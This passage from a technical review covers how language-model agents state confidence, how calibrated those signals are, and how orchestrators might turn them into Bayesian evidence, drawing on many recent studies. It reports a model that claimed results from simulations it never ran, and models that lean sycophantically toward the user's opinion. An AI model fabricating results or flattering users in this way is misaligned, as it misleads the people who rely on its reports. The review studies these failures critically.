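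Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. It fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop was weak evidence that an agent had noticed trouble. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, below its true success rate, while its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. An orchestrator that stopped runs when Claude's confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs at nearly the same rate as failing ones. Gemini's AUROC, by contrast, rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

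The bug-finding prompt reduced the calibration error of all three models, at about twice the cost per review ($0.52 instead of $0.23). It lowered GPT's forecasts by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failing ones, so GPT became less confident without getting better at telling the two apart. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those larger gaps suggest that the search for bugs turned up real information, but with so few tasks they could be due to chance.

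### Why recalibration adds no evidence

Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT's standard reviews to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt left ECE at 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues don't describe testing the fitted curve on separate tasks, so 0.01 may be optimistic. Even if the figure holds up, scaling gives the orchestrator no new evidence about any particular patch. If scaling turns every "90%" into "42%", the report's likelihood ratio is unchanged, because working patches get that report as often as before, and so do failing ones.

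AUROC gives a rough idea of how large such likelihood ratios can be. Suppose the scores of working and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width. For a score one standard deviation above the midpoint between the curves,

$$\ln \mathrm{LR}=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.58 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3. That raises a 35% prior to 42%, and a score equally far below the midpoint lowers it to 29%. With an AUROC of 0.64 the ratio is 1.7. Real scores from these agents bunch up near the top of the scale and don't form bell curves, but the calculation shows why a perfectly rescaled GPT review would rarely stray far from the base rate.

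The signal that best separates successes from failures can also be poorly calibrated. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of GPT's forecasts from before and after the work, the AUROC was 0.68, the best in the study, but the ECE was 0.44, the worst of any method for that model. Taking the lower forecast gave an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.32. An orchestrator that takes the forecast at face value should therefore use the lower one, while an orchestrator that learns how often tasks succeed at each forecast level should use the higher one, if its advantage holds in a test on more than 100 tasks.

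How to interpret a reviewer's confidence also depends on which model wrote the patch. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT reviewers gave an average confidence of 74% to GPT's patches and 51% to Gemini's. Gemini reviewers gave 91% to GPT's patches and 72% to Gemini's. GPT did write more working patches than Gemini, so some of this gap may be justified, but an 80% rating from a given reviewer is unlikely to have the same likelihood ratio for both models' patches.

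### Short answers and text labels

All three models have successors, and some newer models do much better on easier kinds of question. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and give a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, the wording of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. A guesser who always says 25% would expect to score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

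The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the best models score well partly because they know the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and a forecaster with that accuracy who said 82.7% every time would score 0.143. The model scored better, at 0.103, so it has some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Some of that ability may just be recognizing that a question about a kiosk is harder than a sum, which would help less on a set of similar tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex's standard reviews of patches scored 0.40, worse than the 0.23 that a constant forecast of 35% would have scored.

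In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had 19 language models label texts for qualities such as emotion, humour and politeness, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The median expected calibration error over 15 tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 models ranged from 0.167 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the OpenAI and Google models ran at low reasoning effort. In *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, so more reasoning might have improved the OpenAI and Google results here too.

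These models also differ in how accurate they are when their confidence is high. On the median task, Fable 5.1 gave a confidence of 90 or more to 19% of the texts, and 95% of those labels were right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 90 or more to 76% of the texts, and 74% of those labels were right. A label counts as right if it matches a single reference label, but trained human annotators often disagree on these questions.

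Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. When Jev labelled figurative language with a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 97.5% of the time. When it rated empathy in peer-support conversations, it gave at least 0.9 to 78% of the items and was right on 38% of those, compared with 37% of all items. The empathy figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. A user could not have told from the confidence scores alone that they were reliable for figurative language but not for empathy, so Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking a small labelled sample for each new task.

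### Confident wrong answers

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on work closer to an agent's usual job. Each of six flagship models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. Every model was less accurate when the folder also held many irrelevant documents than when it held only the documents that contained the answer.

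With the small folder, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 83% were right. A report in that range therefore had a likelihood ratio of one. Results with the full folder were more varied. Sánchez gives the accuracy for each range of stated confidence, from which the likelihood ratios can be calculated.

| Model and stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Likelihood ratio |
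|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, 90 to 100 | 96 | 22 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, below 90 | 1 | 4 | 0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5, 90 to 100 | 72 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5, 80 to 89 | 17 | 9 | 0.46 |
| Claude Fable 5, below 80 | 6 | 5 | 0.29 |

Confidence in the eighties from Fable 5 is evidence that the answer is wrong, since only 65% of those answers were right, compared with 81% of its answers overall. Low confidence from GPT-5.6-sol also seems to be strong evidence of a wrong answer, but it occurred only five times. The ratios are less certain than the counts suggest, because three attempts at the same question are not independent.

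Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but that figure depends heavily on the grading. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%. These grading errors also affect the likelihood ratios in the table. Confident wrong answers remained common under every scoring Sánchez tried, though their exact share is uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests.

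### Signals beyond the stated number

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how the orchestrator asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a decision to answer or pass when wrong answers lost points. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model passed in 27% of those cases. An observation model learned with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

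Ghosh and colleagues also compared three signals on the same 842 questions, after calibrating each one. They measured resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how far a signal separates likely successes from likely failures. The verbal labels had the lowest ECE, 0.037, but also the lowest resolution, 0.032, so choosing a signal by ECE alone would have selected the least informative one. Agreement among ten sampled answers had nearly twice the ECE, 0.070, and twice the resolution, 0.064. The labels looked well calibrated because, once converted into probabilities, they stayed close to the base rate.

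In other small models, stated confidence barely varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same questions and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher on average. For Gemma-3-4B, which answered 16% of the questions correctly, the ECE was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.78 for stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, so neither signal is better calibrated in general.

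Two studies of the models' internal workings help explain the mismatch. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested how well a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, predict the confidence it will report. Activations just before the answer accounted for about 20% of the variation in reported confidence, and changing them had no effect on the report. Activations just after the answer accounted for about 75%. Stated confidence therefore seems to come from a separate assessment of the question and answer together, not from the probabilities that produced the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the inflation to a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting just the ten most important components improved calibration considerably.

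If a model's activations contain information that its stated confidence leaves out, an orchestrator could read them directly. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tried this with three small open coding models, two from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and one from DeepSeek, on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. They recorded the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the run, and fitted a logistic regression to predict success. On held-out runs, this probe had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for calibrated token probabilities.

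The bell-curve calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 4 for a fairly high score at an AUROC of 0.84, enough to raise a 35% prior to 69%. That would be far stronger evidence than GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews provided, but the tasks were much smaller, and Mammen and colleagues did not test stated confidence on them. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, which vendors of closed models don't usually provide.

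### What does the signal represent?

A score can predict success without measuring the strength of the evidence. It might reflect how familiar a question looks. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this on simple questions with two possible answers, such as which of two patches in an image has the higher contrast. They used the gap between the model's logits (raw scores) for the two answers, which is already on a log-odds scale because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the answers' probabilities.

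If the gap measures the evidence in the image plus some noise, the model should be more confident on easier images when it is right and less confident on them when it is wrong. The evidence in an easy image strongly favors the right answer, so noise that causes an error only barely outweighs it. Kumaran and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B on all three of their visual tasks, and in Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash 3 with one exception. They also found it when Qwen and Gemma 3 judged from memory which of two cities had more people.

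On harder questions about blurred scenes full of objects, answers with a larger gap were still more likely to be right, even among equally blurred images. But confidence in wrong answers no longer fell as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues consider the matter unresolved because nobody knows how the evidence in such a scene should add up, or therefore what pattern a correct signal would produce. This problem is even worse for software patches.

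One of their experiments shows that a model's confidence can be good evidence even when it is poorly calibrated. They told Qwen to withdraw each of its contrast judgments unless it was at least 60% likely to be right. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were right. But it withdrew 88% of its answers, and 91% of those were also right, so it applied the 60% threshold very badly even though it ranked its answers very well.

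Their tests can't show whether the gap is a true probability or only the raw strength of the evidence. A true probability would already allow for unreliable images. But if the gap reflects only raw evidence, the same gap would mean a lower chance of being right when the images are poor, and an observation model learned on clear images would overstate the evidence from poor ones.

### Training for calibrated confidence

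Rescaling can't add information to a report, but training can change what the model puts into it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence $q$:

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Without the first term, the best expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, and the model could reach the maximum of zero by giving answers that are certainly wrong with a confidence of 0%.

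Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with almost the same accuracy. On six other question sets, the AUROC was 0.68 but the ECE was 0.21. The model could still rank its answers on unfamiliar questions, but its confidence no longer matched how often it was right. An orchestrator can correct for that if it has some labelled results from the new questions. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's answer-token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC than the new reward produced, 0.72, despite an ECE of 0.36.

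In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence twice. The target for the first number, given before any reasoning, is the share of several attempts at the question that succeed. The target for the second, given after the answer, is whether that answer is correct. On mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.81, while the best method that used a single number had an ECE of 0.059. The 30-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.80. A rival method that asked for confidence only before the reasoning nearly matched that ECE, at 0.023, but had an AUROC of 0.51.

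Finlay and colleagues do not test one possible use of the two numbers. If both are calibrated, the first is a prior based on the question, and the second is a posterior that also takes the answer into account. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio of whatever the reasoning revealed. An orchestrator could apply that ratio to its own prior without counting the question's difficulty twice. The evidence might be weak, though. On question sets outside its training, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points when it was right and fell by an average of 4 when it was wrong.

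It is hard to train a model that always writes "95%" to vary its stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before any such training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model produces, and Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from each number is proportional to how often the model writes it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise during training. However, in their final results, the trained model's AUROC averaged 0.82 over eight sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.72 for the original.

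Their remedy is to fine-tune the model first on its own responses, each labeled with a new confidence value halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that response. All values appear equally often, so reinforcement learning starts from a model that already uses the whole scale. On the mathematics sets, adding this step reduced the ECE after reinforcement learning from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On other subjects, fine-tuning alone improved the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but worsened the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. All three training studies used models of at most 30 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics and question answering, where answers are much easier to check than a patch to a large repository.

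## Can a language model estimate the likelihood itself?

Training a model to state better confidence requires many questions with known answers. Learning how often an agent writes "90%" about good and bad patches requires a record of its past work. An orchestrator facing a new kind of task may have neither. It could instead ask a language model to estimate the likelihood directly, meaning how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false.

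A likelihood produced by prompting a model is a judgment about the evidence, and it can be as wrong as a stated confidence. Unlike a likelihood estimated from the model's past answers, it is not a frequency that anyone can check against the record. But it should contain no base rate, so the orchestrator could combine it with its own prior without first dividing a base rate out.

### Typicality ratings as likelihoods

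In *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making*, Amin (2026) proposes a way to estimate likelihoods with language models and applies it to job applications. Each applicant belongs to one of four groups: clear rejects (prior probability 65%), candidates for a phone screen (25%), candidates for an interview (8%) and strong hires (2%). For each group, a separate prompt tells each of five models to assume that the applicant belongs to it and to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the résumé would be. The median rating, divided by ten, serves as the likelihood for that group. The system then applies Bayes' rule, and if it orders a phone screen, it repeats the process on the notes from the call.

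Suppose a résumé's median ratings are 2 for a clear reject, 4 for a phone screen, 8 for an interview and 9 for a strong hire. The posterior is 42% for a clear reject, 32% for a phone screen, 21% for an interview and 6% for a strong hire. The résumé looks much more like a strong hire's than a clear reject's, but clear rejects are so common that "clear reject" is still the most probable group.

The method's weak point is converting typicality to probability. It treats evidence rated 8 as twice as probable as evidence rated 4, but nothing about the scale ensures this. The problem is clearest with rare evidence. If one strong hire in 100 has won a major programming contest, compared with one clear reject in 100,000, a win has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. But a win is untypical of both groups, so both ratings should be low, and the ratio between them can't be that large.

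Amin tested the system on 1,000 synthetic résumés, where its mistakes and phone screens cost a total of $562,000, compared with $856,000 when GPT-4o scored each résumé and a fixed threshold decided who got an interview. A fairer comparison is a majority vote of the same five models, which cost $698,000. The simulation satisfied the method's assumptions. Amin drew the applicants from the same 65/25/8/2 distribution that the system used as its prior. Replacing that prior with equal probabilities raised the cost to $794,000, a larger increase than removing any other component caused. Simulated phone-screen performance depended only on the applicant's group, so it was independent of the résumé given that group.

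One of Amin's theoretical arguments for the method is mistaken. He argues that a model's posterior can't be adjusted to a new prior even if the old prior is known, because dividing out the old prior gives only likelihood ratios. But Bayes' rule requires only these ratios, and Amin's own update relies on this. The adjustment is difficult in practice because usually nobody knows what prior the model used.

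### A test on real events

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried typicality ratings on questions about real events. The questions come from ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines prediction-market questions with questions about data series, such as whether a share price will rise. Murphy's forecasting agent searches the web for up to ten steps, and at each step it updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against.

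For 80 of these questions, Murphy replayed the agent's searches and calculated a second forecast with Bayes' rule. Some questions had several resolution dates, so they covered 154 events in total. After each search $t$, Gemini-3-Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, $r_t(1)$, and, in a separate call, if it were no, $r_t(0)$. The update adds up the evidence in log-odds:

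$$\log\frac{b_T}{1-b_T}=\log\frac{b_0}{1-b_0}+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\log\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5}$$

Here $b_0$ is the prior, $b_T$ is the final forecast, and $\alpha$ is the tempering exponent. The prior was the market price where there was one and 50% otherwise. The added 0.5 stops a rating of zero from producing an infinite weight and limits the likelihood ratio of any one search to 21.

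Murphy scored the forecasts with the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one that always forecasts 50% gets 50. The versions of the update differed in whether the rater was given the raw search results or a short summary of them, and in its other inputs.

| Forecast | What else the rater saw | Best exponent | Brier Index | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
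| Prior alone | | | 63.1 | 0.117 |
| Ratings of raw results | Nothing | 0.05 | 63.1 | 0.114 |
| Ratings of raw results | Search query | 0.05 | 63.1 | 0.112 |
| Ratings of raw results | Query, all earlier results | 0 | 63.1 | 0.117 |
| Ratings of raw results | Query, agent's evidence summary | 0.35 | 64.9 | 0.097 |
| Ratings of raw results | Query, agent's evidence summary, all earlier results | 0.20 | 64.3 | 0.093 |
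| Ratings of summarized results | Query, agent's evidence summary | 0.35 | 65.1 | 0.107 |
| Ratings of summarized results | Query, earlier summarized results | 0.20 | 65.2 | 0.126 |
| Ratings of summarized results | Query, agent's evidence summary, earlier summarized results | 0.35 | 65.7 | 0.103 |
| Agent's own running estimate | | | 70.4 | 0.083 |

The agent's own estimate was clearly more accurate than the explicit updates. Converted back to Brier scores, the prior scored 0.136, the best explicit update 0.117 and the agent 0.088, so the explicit update achieved about two fifths of the agent's improvement over the prior. That fraction may be too high, because Murphy chose each exponent using the same 80 questions used for the scores. The ranking among the better explicit updates is uncertain, since removing the agent's evidence summary from the best version raised the Brier score by 0.006,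 with a 95% interval from −0.012 to 0.029.

The exponents may be low because the update counts repeated evidence more than once, or because the ratings are poor estimates of the likelihoods. If eight searches find versions of the same news story, and each gets ratings of 8 for yes and 4 for no, the untempered update goes from 50% to 99.4%. With an exponent of 0.35, it goes to 86%. If the ratings are poor estimates, the update should discount them even when every search finds something new.

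Overcounting can't be the whole explanation. A rater that sees all the earlier results and judges only what the new ones add is estimating exactly the quantity that Bayes' rule requires, so good ratings of this kind would need no discount. But when the rater saw the query and all the earlier raw results, the best exponent was zero, meaning the ratings made the forecast worse. The length of the raw results may have contributed, since they averaged 7,571 characters per search, compared with 798 for the summaries. Even with summaries, though, the best exponent never exceeded 0.35.

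Many of these judgements are also inherently difficult. An article about a company's earnings is about as typical of a world where its shares rise over the next three months as of one where they fall. Any real difference may be too small to show on a scale of whole numbers, so errors in the ratings can easily outweigh it. Murphy also tried asking for the log likelihood ratio in a single call. The answers were too large and often had the wrong sign, and the forecasts were worse than with separate ratings.

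The agent's own estimate could also change without new search results. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five attempts, the agent stayed at 65% through several inconclusive searches, then dropped to 28% when it submitted its forecast. It had concluded from pages it had already read that the site used static map images, which are slow to update. The answer was no, and the average forecast of the five attempts was 57%. An update that adds one fixed weight per search can't change the weight it gave to earlier evidence.

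Murphy's result is a failure of these likelihood estimates rather than of Bayes' rule, whose output depends on the likelihoods it receives. The ratings came from Gemini-3-Flash, while Murphy's main forecasting results used the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro, so a better rater might narrow the gap. The experiment also doesn't test an observation model fitted to outcomes, which would learn from past questions how often each pair of ratings appears when the answer is yes and when it is no. Murphy fitted only the exponent to outcomes, and the exponent can shrink every weight but can't correct a rater that is reliable about elections and useless about share prices.

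Elicited likelihoods did better in an experiment on medical records. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and asked whether the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. Each model had to answer with a single character, and the researchers used that character's token probability as the model's belief. They also elicited the likelihood of the new measurements with and without diabetes, and used these likelihoods to calculate what the second answer should have been.

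The stated and calculated posteriors typically differed by 24 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. For every model except GPT-4o, the calculated posterior predicted the diagnosis better than the stated one. In Murphy's test, the model's own estimate was better. One possible reason for the difference is that Murphy's agent could reason about the evidence before giving a probability, while the models in the diabetes test had to answer immediately. Another is that blood glucose has a well-studied relationship to diabetes, which a model can learn from training data, while there is no such record for a news article about a one-off event.

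### Do models follow Bayes' rule on their own?

If models updated correctly by themselves, an orchestrator could give them all the evidence and use the probability they returned. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). For two rival claims $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, it compares the update that the model's own likelihoods call for with the update the model makes:

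$$\mathrm{BCC}=\mathrm{Corr}\!\left(\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\;\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right)$$

The researchers took all these probabilities from the model's token probabilities for the text of the claims and the evidence. Across 6,460 combinations, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters. It rose steadily with model size, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coefficient and the logarithm of parameter count. The models had no training beyond predicting text, so the trend may not extend to today's much larger models, which developers also train to follow instructions and reason.

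A correlation does not measure the size of the updates, so a model whose updates were always half as large as they should be could still score a perfect 1. All the models updated too little. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 3 on average in the larger Qwen model, and 24% of that model's updates went in the wrong direction. The coefficient also compares a model's updates only with its own likelihoods, so a model with badly wrong likelihoods would still score well if its updates matched them.

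In two-player poker, by contrast, Llama-3.1-70B's updates were three to six times too large. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 of the model's beliefs about the opponent's hand with a correct Bayesian posterior that took the opponent's actions into account. The correlation between the model's updates and the correct ones was only about 0.06. The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the correct figure was 66%. A tempering exponent could shrink such updates, but it couldn't make them follow the evidence.

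Models can also respond to who holds an opinion instead of its value as evidence. This tendency, called sycophancy, is hard to measure because another person's opinion can be a legitimate reason to change one's mind. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated sycophancy from legitimate updating by attributing the same opinion either to a named third party or to the user. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and what different cultures consider acceptable. All six models compared moved further towards the opinion when it was the user's. The extra shift multiplied the odds by 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 1.9 for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and by 3.2 for one with 1 billion.

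Atwell and colleagues also compared each model's stated posterior with the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Deferring to the user usually increased the error when the model had already moved too far towards the user's view, and reduced it when the model had moved too little, because one bias partly cancelled the other. However, they calculated the implied posterior without treating the user's opinion as evidence, so even a justified response to a well-informed user counts as an error.

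An orchestrator could trigger the same bias by sharing its current estimate with an agent. The agent's reply might then lean towards that estimate, and the orchestrator would count its own estimate as new evidence. Murphy guarded against this by removing the running probability from the evidence summary before showing the summary to the rater.

### When the likelihoods are given

Reasoning models are much better at the calculation itself. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with invented worlds containing eight classes of protein and six experiments. The prompt gave the prior, the exact probability distributions for every measurement and the results so far, and the model had to return a posterior. Five open models answering without reasoning soon drifted far from the correct posterior. They also used their beliefs to choose the next experiment, and by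 the end they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did.

The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior when it was switched on, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the ideal agent. In a harder version of the task, the likelihoods had no exact formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

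Filbry and colleagues also used the game of Twenty Questions, in which the model has to supply its own likelihoods, such as the probability of a "yes" to "Does it swim?" for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with those likelihoods for up to ten questions. Papamarkou and colleagues designed their orchestrator so that the models it consults need not be Bayesian. Filbry and colleagues argue that such strict external frameworks may no longer be necessary for reasoning models, though they still recommend keeping an explicit record of the belief. But the prompt gave the likelihoods in the protein worlds, and those in Twenty Questions concerned familiar facts about animals. A model assessing a patch to an unfamiliar repository would have neither given likelihoods nor familiar facts to rely on.

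The explicit record matters because models can contradict themselves between conversations. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair given someone's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns $1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, they found Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and type of test. When they asked the questions in the same chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

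Amin and Murphy both ask for the rating under each hypothesis in a separate call. This is consistent with probability theory, since the two likelihoods don't have to add up to one. But the update depends on the ratio between the ratings, and the model distorts that ratio if it uses the scale differently in each call. Asking for both ratings in one call might help, though Murphy got worse results when he tried to get the whole ratio at once.

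### Training models to update

Researchers have also trained models to make better updates directly. In an approach called Bayesian teaching, Linlu Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, then sees which one the user prefers, and so learns how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the flights the user actually preferred.

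Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined these models, focusing on 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the user's true choices. The original model's agreement was close to the one in three expected by chance. The two trained models probably differ because the assistant's recommendations depend only on what it has seen so far, while the user's true choices also depend on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. Training on those choices therefore teaches the model to make guesses that the evidence doesn't support.

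The Bayesian training also changed the models internally. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's preferences from the activations of both trained models, and those of the Bayes-trained model were closer to the correct posterior. They then put each model's estimates into the formula for the best recommendation. The Bayes-trained model's recommendations were already about as good as its estimates allowed, but the other model's recommendations did not use all the information in its activations. Transferring the Bayes-trained model's estimates to the other model improved that model's recommendations, but not to the level of the Bayes-trained model's.

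Atwell and colleagues tried a training method that needs no correct answers. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on the 600 of its own posteriors that came closest to those implied by its priors and likelihoods. Afterwards, attributing an opinion to the user instead of a third party multiplied the odds by only 1.1, down from 3.2. However, the third party's opinion, which had barely affected the original model, now multiplied the odds by 1.9. The total shift towards the user's opinion therefore fell only from a factor of 3.2 to 2.2. The model had mostly learned to treat the user like anyone else, while becoming more responsive to other people's opinions. The method doesn't check whether the model's likelihoods are right, so it can make updates more consistent without making them more accurate.

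Bayesian teaching avoids that problem because the designers of the flight task know that the simulated user always picks the flight that best fits its preferences, which gives them the true likelihood. Nobody can write down such a rule for how a coding agent's messages depend on whether its patch works, so that relationship has to be estimated from past patches with known test results.

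## How is an observation model learned from an agent's past tasks?

To estimate how an agent's messages depend on the true answer to a question, a developer needs a log of finished tasks and a precise version of the question. The orchestrator's decision should depend on the answer, and someone should be able to check it later. For a coding agent, "Does the patch pass the full test suite?" meets both conditions. "Is the patch well designed?" fails the second because reviewers might never agree on the answer.

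The developer then reduces each message to a few features, such as the stated confidence and the results of automatic checks, because a log of a few hundred tasks is too small to estimate how probable a whole page of text is under success and under failure. Even a few features can be too many. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, sorted simulated agent runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and used a group only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, the usable groups covered only 21% of the runs they wanted to assess; with 4,800, they covered about 80%.

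Dropping features loses information too. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) give the example of four models that each answer yes or no. If the orchestrator keeps only the number of yes answers, it can't tell whether two yes votes came from reliable or unreliable models. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest testing whether richer features would substantially change the predictions or actions on held-out tasks.

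Next, the developer pairs each set of features with an outcome label, which records what was later found to be true about that task. The features must not give away the label. Vazhentsev and colleagues remove the final evaluation result and any observation that directly reveals it. If an agent's last action triggers the evaluation, they use only the steps before it. If these were left in, a line such as "all hidden tests passed" would predict the outcome very well in the log but would be missing when the orchestrator needed a prediction.

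After fitting the model, the developer checks its probabilities on tasks not used in the fit. If several agents attempted the same task, all of those attempts should be in the fitting set or all in the test set. Vazhentsev and colleagues follow this rule when they fit on one agent's runs and test on another's, because the model could otherwise score better by having learned which tasks were easy.

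### A log of 200 tasks

Suppose a coding agent has attempted 200 tasks and the log records only whether it stated a confidence of at least 90%.

| Agent's report | Patch worked | Patch failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 45 | 70 |
| Below 90% | 15 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 140 |

The agent reported at least 90% confidence for 45 of 60 working patches (75%) and 70 of 140 failing ones (50%). The likelihood ratio for such a report is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, so with a prior of 30%, it raises the probability of success to only 39%. A report below 90% has a ratio of 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 and lowers the probability to 18%, so it is stronger evidence than a report of 90% or more.

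These ratios are estimates from a limited number of cases. The standard error of the logarithm of the first ratio is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac1{45}-\frac1{60}+\frac1{70}-\frac1{140}}\approx 0.113$$

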